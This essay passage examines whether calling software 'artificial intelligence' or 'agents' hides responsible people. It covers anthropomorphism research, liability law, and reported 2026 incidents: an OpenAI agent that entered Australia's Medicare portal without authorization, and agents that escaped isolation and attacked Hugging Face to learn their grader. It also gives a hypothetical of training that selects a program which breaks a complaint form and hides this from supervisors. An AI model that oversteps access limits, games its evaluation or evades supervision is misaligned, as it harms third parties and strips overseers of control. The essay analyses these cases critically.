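None of these experiments measured whether people confide in a machine because of what others call it. Someone who tells a chatbot about her divorce probably responds more to how it answers than to the word "intelligence" in an advertisement. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) says that interface design in particular encourages people to see language models as human.

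Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what another person thinks or feels) predicted both how human a model seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not how human the model seemed. People may therefore rely on a chatbot because it gives good answers, without misunderstanding what it is. Changing the vocabulary would not affect that kind of trust, and may not need to if the answers are good.

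Alombert would stop chatbots from saying "I", and there is some evidence that the pronoun matters. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on chatbot design, reports that first-person pronouns and emotive language make output seem more credible and less risky. One of its sources is an experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, in which a simulated language model called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text, with or without a voice. Adding the voice made the system seem more human and its information seem more accurate. Saying "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one of the contexts they tried. Banning "I" while allowing a warm voice might therefore target the less important feature.

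Companies also take a risk when they make a product seem human. According to *Humanizing Machines*, people expect more of such a product, and a single failure can make them angrier.

Other features can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) lists a human appearance and signs of active listening, such as repeating what the user has just said, much as ELIZA did.

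People also have their own reasons for treating machines like people. *Anthropomorphisme*, by Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues, summarizes an influential theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley. When something puzzles us, we make sense of it using what we know best, other people. We do this more when we want to predict or control the thing, and when we are lonely. Nahon and colleagues mention people who talk to their cars, which they do without marketers telling them that cars are intelligent. Calling a chatbot a "digital automaton" would not reduce a lonely person's desire for company.

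*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) describes anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise, so knowing how the machine works may not prevent it either.

The critics could answer that companies choose the name and the interface together. A firm that sells a "companion" will presumably also give it a warm voice and have it remember birthdays. Experiments that vary only the words may miss what happens when the product behaves as its name suggests. But using a product can also weaken the message. In Chen's second study, people who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta, whose answers were dry and often contradictory, rated language models lower on cognitive capacities than people who only watched the video.

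### The proposed replacements

The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a 1976 passage in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He warned that such a researcher might mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested naming the part "G0034" instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

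"G0034" is a good name for code under examination because it implies nothing about what the code can do. But newspaper readers wouldn't understand a warning about "G0034", so people who want to rename the whole field have looked for descriptive names.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who worked on the trust experiment with Inie and colleagues, prefers "probabilistic automation". The group argues that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, and that discussions become clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. "Probabilistic automation" prompts useful questions, such as which task a company has automated and how often the system gets it wrong. The term fits language models and programs that estimate the risk of default. But it leaves out much of what the field has produced, including the theorem prover that Newell and Simon brought to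 Dartmouth, which followed rules of logic. It also covers machines outside the field, such as slot machines.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term and describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text. Factories extrude pasta and plastic pipe, so the image discourages people from looking for a speaker behind the words. It also suggests that all the output is of equal quality, which is a poor description of a proof that a computer has verified.

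Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur and former member of parliament, suggested in 2019 that people say SALAMI, short for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". He then asked whether a SALAMI could have emotions, or whether anyone could fall in love with one. The joke shows how much the usual name helps such questions sound reasonable, but a silly name can make any question sound silly. Turing compared the brain to porridge, and if we called brains that, it would sound absurd to say that porridge falls in love. The full name behind SALAMI also still contains the disputed words "learning" and "inferences", which the acronym hides.

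Luc Julia's term "smart object" is even less useful to the critics. The French, *objet intelligent*, attributes intelligence to a device such as a refrigerator instead of to the program, and "smart" devices were among the examples Alombert complained about. Julia has also favoured "augmented intelligence", which at least attributes the intelligence to the person using the tool. That term fits a surgeon who consults a program before operating, but not a program that rejects loan applications unsupervised.

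Vayre saw Samsung's interests behind Julia's choice of words. Those interests are a reason to check who benefits from the name, though they don't make it inaccurate. "Smart object" makes products sound impressive, which helps anyone who sells them. By the same test, "probabilistic automation" seems fairly free of commercial bias, because it is hard to imagine a company using it to market a product.

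Inie and colleagues report that in 2022 Emily Tucker, director of the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school, announced that the center would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", because the public might assume that the technologies were more capable than they are. Its staff would instead say as specifically as possible what each technology does, name the companies behind it, and treat people rather than machines as the ones who act. The center did not adopt a single substitute term.

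Of all the proposals, this policy comes closest to what Canguilhem and Alombert want, because writers who have to name a company cannot hide it. The policy makes sentences longer, and it works best when the writer knows who built the system and how. It is less helpful for discussing the field as a whole. A researcher studying how AI has affected employment in a hundred industries needs a general term, and if she avoids "AI" she will have to invent another.

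Even if the technology had a dry name, the stories people already know would still influence how they think about it. In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says that fiction about thinking machines has shaped the public's imagination. One of her examples is Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe", in which computers have the dry name "logics" but one still becomes sentient.

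### A definition in law

Legislators had to decide what to regulate before this dispute was settled. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

The Act's introductory recitals explain "autonomy" more modestly than the word suggests, as some independence from human involvement and an ability to operate without human intervention, which a dishwasher also has. Inference distinguishes AI systems from simpler software, and the recitals exclude programs that only carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people.

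Suppose a theatre's software refuses refunds less than a week before a show because the manager wrote that rule. The Act's definition of "AI system" excludes that software but includes a program that works out from past sales which shows will be popular and sets ticket prices accordingly. Both programs calculate, and both are automata, so replacing "AI system" with either of the critics' words would make the Act cover far more software.

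The Act's definition doesn't require a machine to understand anything. Alombert, who denies that any machine is intelligent, could accept it, and so could someone who believes that some machines are. The Act does use "infers" and "decisions", and Inie and colleagues count "decide" among the words that portray a machine as a thinker. But companies' duties depend on the definition, so they would stay the same if legislators replaced "AI system" with "SALAMI" throughout and changed nothing else.

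### Does a name have to describe?

Defenders of the name can make a similar argument about ordinary speech. John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1843 that the English town of Dartmouth was named for its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but would not have to be renamed if an earthquake moved the river. The name only has to identify the town. Dartmouth College, where "artificial intelligence" became the name of a field, is in New Hampshire, and its name does not confuse people. On this view, "artificial intelligence" now refers to certain programs and the research behind them, and its accuracy no longer matters.

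The critics can reply that "intelligence", unlike "Dartmouth", is still an everyday word. People don't infer anything about rivers from the college's name, but a patient who hears that her hospital has bought an artificial intelligence may well infer that it understands her case. Langer's first experiment gives the critics some support, since people associated "artificial intelligence" with more human characteristics than they did "computer program".

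The old Japanese term for schizophrenia shows that an established name can do harm. It meant roughly "mind-split disease", and many psychiatrists were reluctant to say it to their patients. After the profession replaced it in 2002, more doctors told patients their diagnosis. But psychiatrists had an association that could change the official term. Nobody has that authority over "AI", which appears in laws, job titles and company names.

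Bender and Inie do not think this makes the effort hopeless. In *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, they admit that more accurate wording takes deliberate effort and may feel awkward at first, but point out that people learn patterns of language from one another. They are probably right that an odd phrase can become normal, but people may then stop noticing what it describes. "Computer" used to be the job title of a person who did calculations, and engineers gave the name to a machine that did the same work. Hardly anyone who hears the word now thinks of a clerk, or even of calculation.

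## Does calling systems agents hide the people who are responsible?

Canguilhem said that talk of conscious machines conceals decision-makers, but he did not say from whom. The concealment can be rhetorical, when a company describes a failure so that the public blames the machine, or legal, when the company escapes liability in court for what the machine did. Either can happen without the other. A newspaper may call a program "rogue" even though its owner is paying damages, and a company may apologize publicly without being legally liable.

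Alombert is mostly concerned with the rhetorical kind. In the conversation she and colleagues published in 2026, she says that comparing humans with AI often depoliticizes a question. Hou's experiment gave this little support, since readers of plainer articles did not hold developers more responsible. But those articles described the technology in general, and a company that has just caused an accident has much more reason to choose its words carefully.

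### Robots that would pay for their own damage

The idea of shifting legal responsibility from people to machines came closest to official approval in February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. It argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in other people's hands. It also stated that, at least for the time being, a human being had to be responsible.

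Alombert fears that people who think of robots as persons will want to give them rights, but the Parliament's proposal concerned debts. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and owe money, without implying that they have feelings. The proposal likewise did not require anyone to believe that robots have minds.

Electronic personhood could have left victims with less compensation. Suppose a delivery robot is an electronic person with €50,000 in assets, and it injures a cyclist whose care will cost €2 million. If only the robot is liable, she can recover only €50,000, and its maker keeps the profits. The resolution mentioned compulsory insurance, which could prevent this, but it also raised the possibility of limiting the liability of manufacturers who paid into a compensation fund.

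In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal status for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued that a company is a bad model for a robot's legal status, because people always represent and direct a company. They also thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction, and the French critics say much the same about the public.

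The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, and no EU law gives it to them.

### A chatbot's own words

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not accept applications after the journey. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

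In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. He wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called a remarkable submission. The words "in effect" show that this was Rivers's interpretation, though people often repeat it as the airline's own statement. As he recorded the argument, Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

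In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. A principal is normally responsible for what an agent tells customers, so Air Canada would have weakened its own case by calling the chatbot its agent. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no difference between wrong information from a chatbot and wrong information on an ordinary page, so he did not have to call it an agent or decide what kind of thing it was. He awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

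### The defence of autonomy

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which set this rule, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law does not make defendants liable automatically. If a repair system like the theatre's wiped a customer's records, its maker could not defend itself by saying the software had acted on its own. The maker could still dispute that the software caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or blame the theatre for keeping no backup. Foreseeability is likely to be the hardest question, because companies sell such systems partly for their ability to find solutions nobody specified.

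The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive avoids some of this difficulty by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. However, the directive still allows member states to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

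The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people, damage to their property and the destruction of private data, but it would not help someone whose loan application a program had unfairly rejected. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a second proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

None of these laws regulates what companies call their products. The California law even uses "autonomously", a word the critics dislike, to stop companies from benefiting from it.

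### A question about spending on medicines

Responsibility is harder to assign under criminal law, because many offences require somebody to have intended or known something. Australian authorities faced this problem in 2026, after an OpenAI system opened non-public files on a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

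OpenAI later told the government that the agent had submitted commands through the portal's public page without logging in, and that the server had executed them. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

The company found out in August, while examining its models' past activity after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the delay at 84 days from the breach. Officials were slow too, as the prime minister's office didn't learn of the email for another nine days.

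OpenAI and the Australian government both described the machine as the one that acted. An OpenAI spokesperson said the models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had "scaled the fence".

*Humans must always be responsible for AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) attacks this way of talking. It argues that OpenAI's employees chose the assignment and designed the guardrails, so blaming the AI is like blaming a bullet for a shooting. But it also says that the agent "decided to try a series of different approaches", and the columnist admits to using "rogue AI" as shorthand. The event is hard to report any other way. "OpenAI hacked Medicare" names the company, but it also suggests that somebody there ordered a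 break-in, which nobody has shown.

OpenAI described what its models had done as "misaligned", a term that may be more misleading than "agent". Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT in Melbourne, called the term a bit disingenuous in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". The term makes persistence sound like a departure from the design. She may go too far, since a company can want a program to keep trying without wanting it to break into servers. But the company then has to say where the program should stop.

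Albanese still complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the press regularly called the system "an OpenAI agent". If rhetorical concealment means that people blame a machine and forget its maker, it did not happen here.

### Who answered for it?

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's committee on AI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to attend. In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Kwon apologized and said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to".

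Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent the email. He also suggested that Australian organizations put more money or effort into protecting their websites, since other people might use agents to attack them deliberately. This is sensible advice, but it also asks those organizations to take on part of the burden of dealing with what OpenAI's system did.

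In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon explains why the company had not gone straight to ministers. He thought "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This explanation hides decision-makers at least as well as talk of agents does. Somebody at OpenAI let a model without the usual safeguards reach the internet, and somebody waited a month before telling its victim. Kwon accepted blame for the company, but his answer did not say who these people were.

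The idea of a new kind of actor may have helped OpenAI in one respect. Kwon blamed the "novelty of this situation" when he said the company had learnt to notify people even with partial information. Telling a website's owner that your software has broken into it is not new, and a plainer description might have made the excuse sound weaker. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, separates the two failures. The software did something its makers had not intended, but they were responsible for telling the government once they knew about it.

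The law required less of them than that. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged they could choose whether to notify anyone. Politicians could criticize the delay, but their complaint would have been stronger if OpenAI had broken a duty to report.

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom Information Age interviewed, said that AI agents are "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorized access to restricted data, for example. An agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge the offence requires and attribute it to the person or company that deployed the agent. This would be very difficult if the agent had done something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw.

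The legal gap therefore arises because under the law, as in Alombert's argument, software has no intentions, and the people involved may not have had the relevant one. It does not come from treating the software as a person, so the prosecutor would have had the same problem if everyone involved had said "automaton".

In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They saw no need for further action at that stage. So a public hearing had held the company to account and obtained an apology, but no court had ruled on whether OpenAI or anyone who worked there had committed an offence.

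The government announced on 10 November that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make companies report such incidents and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The review also suggested an offence for companies that develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Under this wording, a model can behave badly and the company should answer for it. A prosecutor would no longer have to show that somebody wanted the break-in, only that the company had neglected reasonable precautions.

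### Whose agent?

One argument for keeping the word "agent" is that in law an agent acts for a principal, so the word leads people to ask whose agent a system is. If a firm sends an employee to buy furniture and she orders a thousand chairs by mistake, the seller can often hold the firm to the contract, provided the firm gave the impression that she was allowed to place such orders. The word "automaton" does not imply a principal, since an automaton may belong to nobody in particular.

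The comparison has limits. The common law normally reserves agency for persons, so a court would have to extend it to software or use it only as an analogy. An employer can also escape liability when an employee acts for her own purposes, and Kwon's statement that the models did things "they were not directed to" sounds a little like that defence.

It would be a weak defence, though. In 1862, English judges held a London omnibus company liable for a driver who had pulled across the road to obstruct a rival. The company had expressly forbidden this, but he did it while doing the company's work. OpenAI's agent was likewise looking for the spending figures it had been sent to find, and it had no business of its own.

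Another reason to call these systems agents is that a company ought to expect them to choose their own steps. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that people set the goals and provide the means, "but agents ultimately decide how they'll get there". Ordinary software follows steps that someone set in advance. If a company describes an agent in the same way, it can call the Medicare breach a bug, an isolated error like a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, and promise to correct it.

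But a company that gives a system a goal and lets it choose the route knows that some possible routes are unacceptable. It can foresee that the system will look for a way around obstacles, even if it cannot predict which one the system will find. The bullet comparison leaves this out, because a bullet does not try another way in when it hits a wall. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. His complaint depends on this kind of behaviour being foreseeable, even if nobody could foresee the particular website.

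The critics can accept all this and still avoid the word "agent". They could call the system an automaton that searches for ways to complete a task and may find ways its operators would have forbidden. That description is longer but gives the same warning. A firm would benefit from this wording only if people assumed that an automaton does nothing unexpected.

China regulates how a product appears to its users. Its rules on AI services that interact in a human-like way took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, and it also addressed emotional dependence on a service. The reminder requirement is close to Alombert's proposal that chatbots should stop saying "I", and it puts the duty on the provider, whatever the product is called. But rules of this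 type would have done nothing about the agent in the Medicare portal, because it did not present itself as a person.

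## What does refusing the word change in an assessment of risk?

On 22 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In it, Elon Musk and many researchers asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that the laboratories were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

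Alombert counts these "digital minds" among the myths of Silicon Valley and thinks no algorithmic consciousness is about to appear. She accepts that the technology is dangerous but thinks the letter poses the problem badly. In her view, people are living through a new industrial revolution that automates mental work, as earlier ones automated manual work, and they should be asking what it does to their minds and societies.

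Her criticism fits very well where the signatories ask whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". With "automata" in place of "minds", the question is much less alarming, since pocket calculators may already outnumber us and nobody worries about it. But the same change does not weaken the sentence about control, because readers have just as much reason for concern if laboratories are building ever more powerful automata that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control.

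Much of the letter also resembles Alombert's proposals. The signatories ask whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, and say that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". They call for new regulators, outside audits, ways of marking generated content, and liability for harm. Alombert wants companies to study the effects of chatbots before releasing them, as drug companies study side effects. The signatories go further and want developers to be confident that a powerful system will have good effects before they build it.

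The letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender and three colleagues describe language models as programs that string words together without regard to meaning. Bender and her co-authors objected publicly, replying that the harms come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems.

### Dangers that begin with writing

Alombert models her own list of dangers on a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for forgetting. Thamus answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will repeat things they have not understood. Alombert finds three dangers here: people lose a skill, their culture stops developing, and they fall under the power of sophists, who sold speeches without caring whether they were true.

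She sees all three again in language models. People who let a program write for them may lose the ability to express themselves, which depends on remembering their own experience and imagining a reader. Their culture may become uniform, though the evidence for this is mixed. What she calls the disinformation industries take the role of the sophists. They can generate false stories in bulk and use fake accounts to make recommendation algorithms spread them.

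In the 2026 conversation, Alombert distinguishes disinformation from distrust. A person who falls for a fake video still believes what she sees. Once everybody knows that any video might be fake, even a genuine recording of a crime may convince nobody. Alombert compares this to Kant's argument that if everyone lied, nobody would believe anything, so nobody could deceive anyone.

Alombert also fears that people will become attached to chatbots. A chatbot is available day and night and requires no patience, while other people disagree, get bored and have troubles of their own. She thinks we learn to live with others by dealing with these difficulties. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott argued that a comfort blanket helps a baby bear separation from its mother and so form relationships. Alombert calls virtual companions "anti-transitional objects" because they never leave or resist, and so do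 the reverse. She mentions American lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots that gave adolescents advice about suicide.

In her account, private control makes all these dangers worse because a few companies decide how the systems work and profit when users cannot do without them.

Specialists share several of her concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from various countries each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each risk.

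| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralization of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus about reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Three of these five are on Alombert's list, as private control, disinformation and distrust. Overreliance, which is close to the loss of skills she describes, ranked eighth, but only twentieth when experts in each area rated severity. She says much less about the other two risks in the table, although she warns that agentic systems are insecure because an attacker can hide instructions in the text they read.

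This gap probably comes from starting with Plato. A scroll can mislead its reader, but it does nothing when nobody reads it. Alombert knows that program code is a form of writing that machines execute, yet she mostly asks how generated text affects its readers. When a company connects a language model to other software, some of the text the model produces is a command that takes effect whether or not anyone reads it.

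### Fifty-four essay writers

As evidence for the loss of skills, Alombert relies on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 students and university employees from the Boston area into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third with no tools. Everyone attended three sessions and wore electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The researchers estimated connectivity, roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another.

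The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them afterwards. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their results did not fully recover. Kosmyna and her colleagues called this effect "cognitive debt", by analogy with money borrowed now and repaid later.

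Alombert reported this in July 2025 as evidence that ChatGPT causes "brain atrophy" and that users find it very hard to return to normal brain activity. She cited a summary in the magazine *Le Grand Continent* for the phrase. Atrophy is the wasting of tissue, which EEG does not measure. The mistake is awkward because she wants people to describe machines more accurately. According to Make Tech Easier, the researchers had asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb" and "brain rot". In 2026 she conceded that the study might not be representative, but she still cited it as evidence that people become dependent.

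In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics involved only two to four essays per group. The MIT team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect on brain activity.

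Stanković and colleagues found contradictions too. The MIT paper reports in one place that people who had stopped using ChatGPT quoted better in the fourth session, and in another that those who had just started using it did. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used nothing, which is hard to explain if every tool adds to cognitive debt. The fourth session also reused earlier topics, and no group kept its old tool for comparison.

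Even the clearest result, on quoting, doesn't show that anybody lost a skill. People are bad at quoting sentences that somebody else wrote, so if ChatGPT wrote most of an essay, we would expect the user to remember it poorly, and she may still be able to write as well as before.

In June 2025, the researchers called their conclusions preliminary because other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, still listed it as a preprint in September 2026. *PAUSE* also cites better evidence for Alombert's worry, an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges between students and a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

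This suggests that people who skip the practice don't learn, which is a more modest claim than atrophy but still a serious one for a school. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility of a cycle in which students delegate work, become less able to do it and so delegate more. It also found that more senior or experienced students did not automatically use AI more responsibly.

When people in the MIT experiment first wrote without tools and then received ChatGPT, their brain activity increased. Kosmyna told Education Week (2025) that timing might therefore matter a great deal. Alombert similarly advises teachers that pupils should learn to construct an argument before they write prompts, just as they learn to multiply on paper before they use a calculator. Pupils need this practice whatever the software is called.

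### Does a machine need a mind to get out of control?

Alombert denies that digital minds are arriving, then turns to a set of dangers in which loss of control hardly appears. A reader could easily infer that people cannot lose control of a machine that has no mind, though she does not argue this.

The inference that a machine poses little risk because it only calculates needs another premise to be valid. That premise might be that a machine that only calculates does only what its makers foresaw. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer counts against this, as do the proofs that language models have since found. Or the premise might be that only a being with intentions can do great harm, but a failing dam can do great harm and has no intentions.

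Stiegler's trading software is a better example than a dam because it reacts to what happens. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, as automated programs responded to one another's sales without any of them wanting a crash. According to the report by US regulators, an automatic pause of five seconds on one exchange was enough for prices to stabilize. For a few minutes, the people in charge had lost control to software that nobody would call a mind, and they regained it because somebody had built a safeguard that worked.

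Norbert Wiener, whose fear of an ant-like state Stiegler cites, warned in 1960 about machines whose operation we cannot interrupt in time. If we use one, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. A machine can have a purpose in this sense without having wishes, just as a thermostat has a target temperature.

We can state a modern version of the problem without mental words. In a hypothetical example, a telephone company gives a program access to its customer service software and trains it to reduce complaints, which usually number 100 a week. The training software compares many trial runs and adjusts the program to make runs like those with the fewest complaints more common. In most of the good runs, the program corrects billing errors, and complaints fall to 60. In a few, it happens to change a setting that breaks the complaint form, and complaints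 fall to 5.

Supervisors watch for broken forms. When they notice one, they stop the run and record its score as 100. If they notice nine times out of ten, runs that break the form average 90.5, which is worse than 60, so training makes them rarer. But in some of these runs the program also happens to leave the company's status page showing that everything works. Supervisors then notice only two times in ten, and the average falls to 24, so training makes these runs more common than honest repairs.

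The company has now selected a program that breaks the form and escapes supervision, but only in the sense that its behavior makes an interruption less likely. Nobody at the company wanted this result, and the explanation doesn't require the program to have wanted it either. Better supervision might have prevented it, but the company's supervision caught only the obvious cases, which helped select one that was hidden.

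The example does not show that such things happen often, or that they could grow into the "loss of control of our civilization" that the letter mentions. For that, a program would have to get around people actively trying to stop it, and probably keep doing so for a long time with access to many other computers. It is reasonable to doubt that any system could do this, but the doubt has to be about how well the system performs and what it can access. A philosophical argument that it has no inner life does not address either question.

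The critics' own view of machines could make them more worried. A human employee would probably realize that the company did not mean for them to break the complaint form. If Stiegler is right that automata cannot interpret, they lack this safeguard.

### Measuring what systems do

The best-known measures of dangerous ability don't depend on whether a system thinks. METR, an American research organization, gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a system succeeds half the time. If a system completes nearly all the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and hardly any that take a day, METR would say its "time horizon" is two hours, even though the system itself might need only a few minutes.

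METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction two months later lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Someone who considers both models automata can accept these numbers without contradiction. The numbers matter for risk because a program that can complete only short tasks is unlikely to get through a long series of obstacles unaided.

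OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on what a model can do, so the company can apply them without deciding whether the model understands what a computer is. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find weaknesses that attackers could use. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, as a precaution, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it named GPT-6 Astra as its first "Critical" model.

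Alombert's use of Simondon helps to explain a weakness in measures like these. If different processes can produce identical results, a program that behaves well in a thousand tests may do so for reasons that don't hold outside them, for instance because it responds to some feature that all the tests share. This is a good argument for studying what happens inside the models, as Lindsey and colleagues did with addition, and the critics could make it without saying anything about intelligence.

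Alombert would also ask who chose the thresholds. She warns that companies can leave out politics when they talk of "alignment", which means making a system's behaviour agree with certain values or goals. A company might align a chatbot perfectly with its own values and still do wrong by giving it to teenagers who don't understand how it works. Likewise, OpenAI can measure its model correctly, but the public may want a say in how much danger is acceptable.

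### Seven hundred agents, described twice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August, as did METR, which had carried out a short independent investigation.

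METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Someone using mental language might write that 700 agents wanted to know how OpenAI was grading them, agreed to work together and broke into another company to find out. A critic of such language might write that OpenAI ran about 1,200 programs behind inadequate barriers, and that commands from 700 of them gave access to another company's computers. Both summaries are accurate enough for a newspaper, but they suggest different responses.

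| | Mental words | Mechanical words |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | The agents shared a goal and disregarded limits | OpenAI rewarded high scores and did not separate the programs properly |
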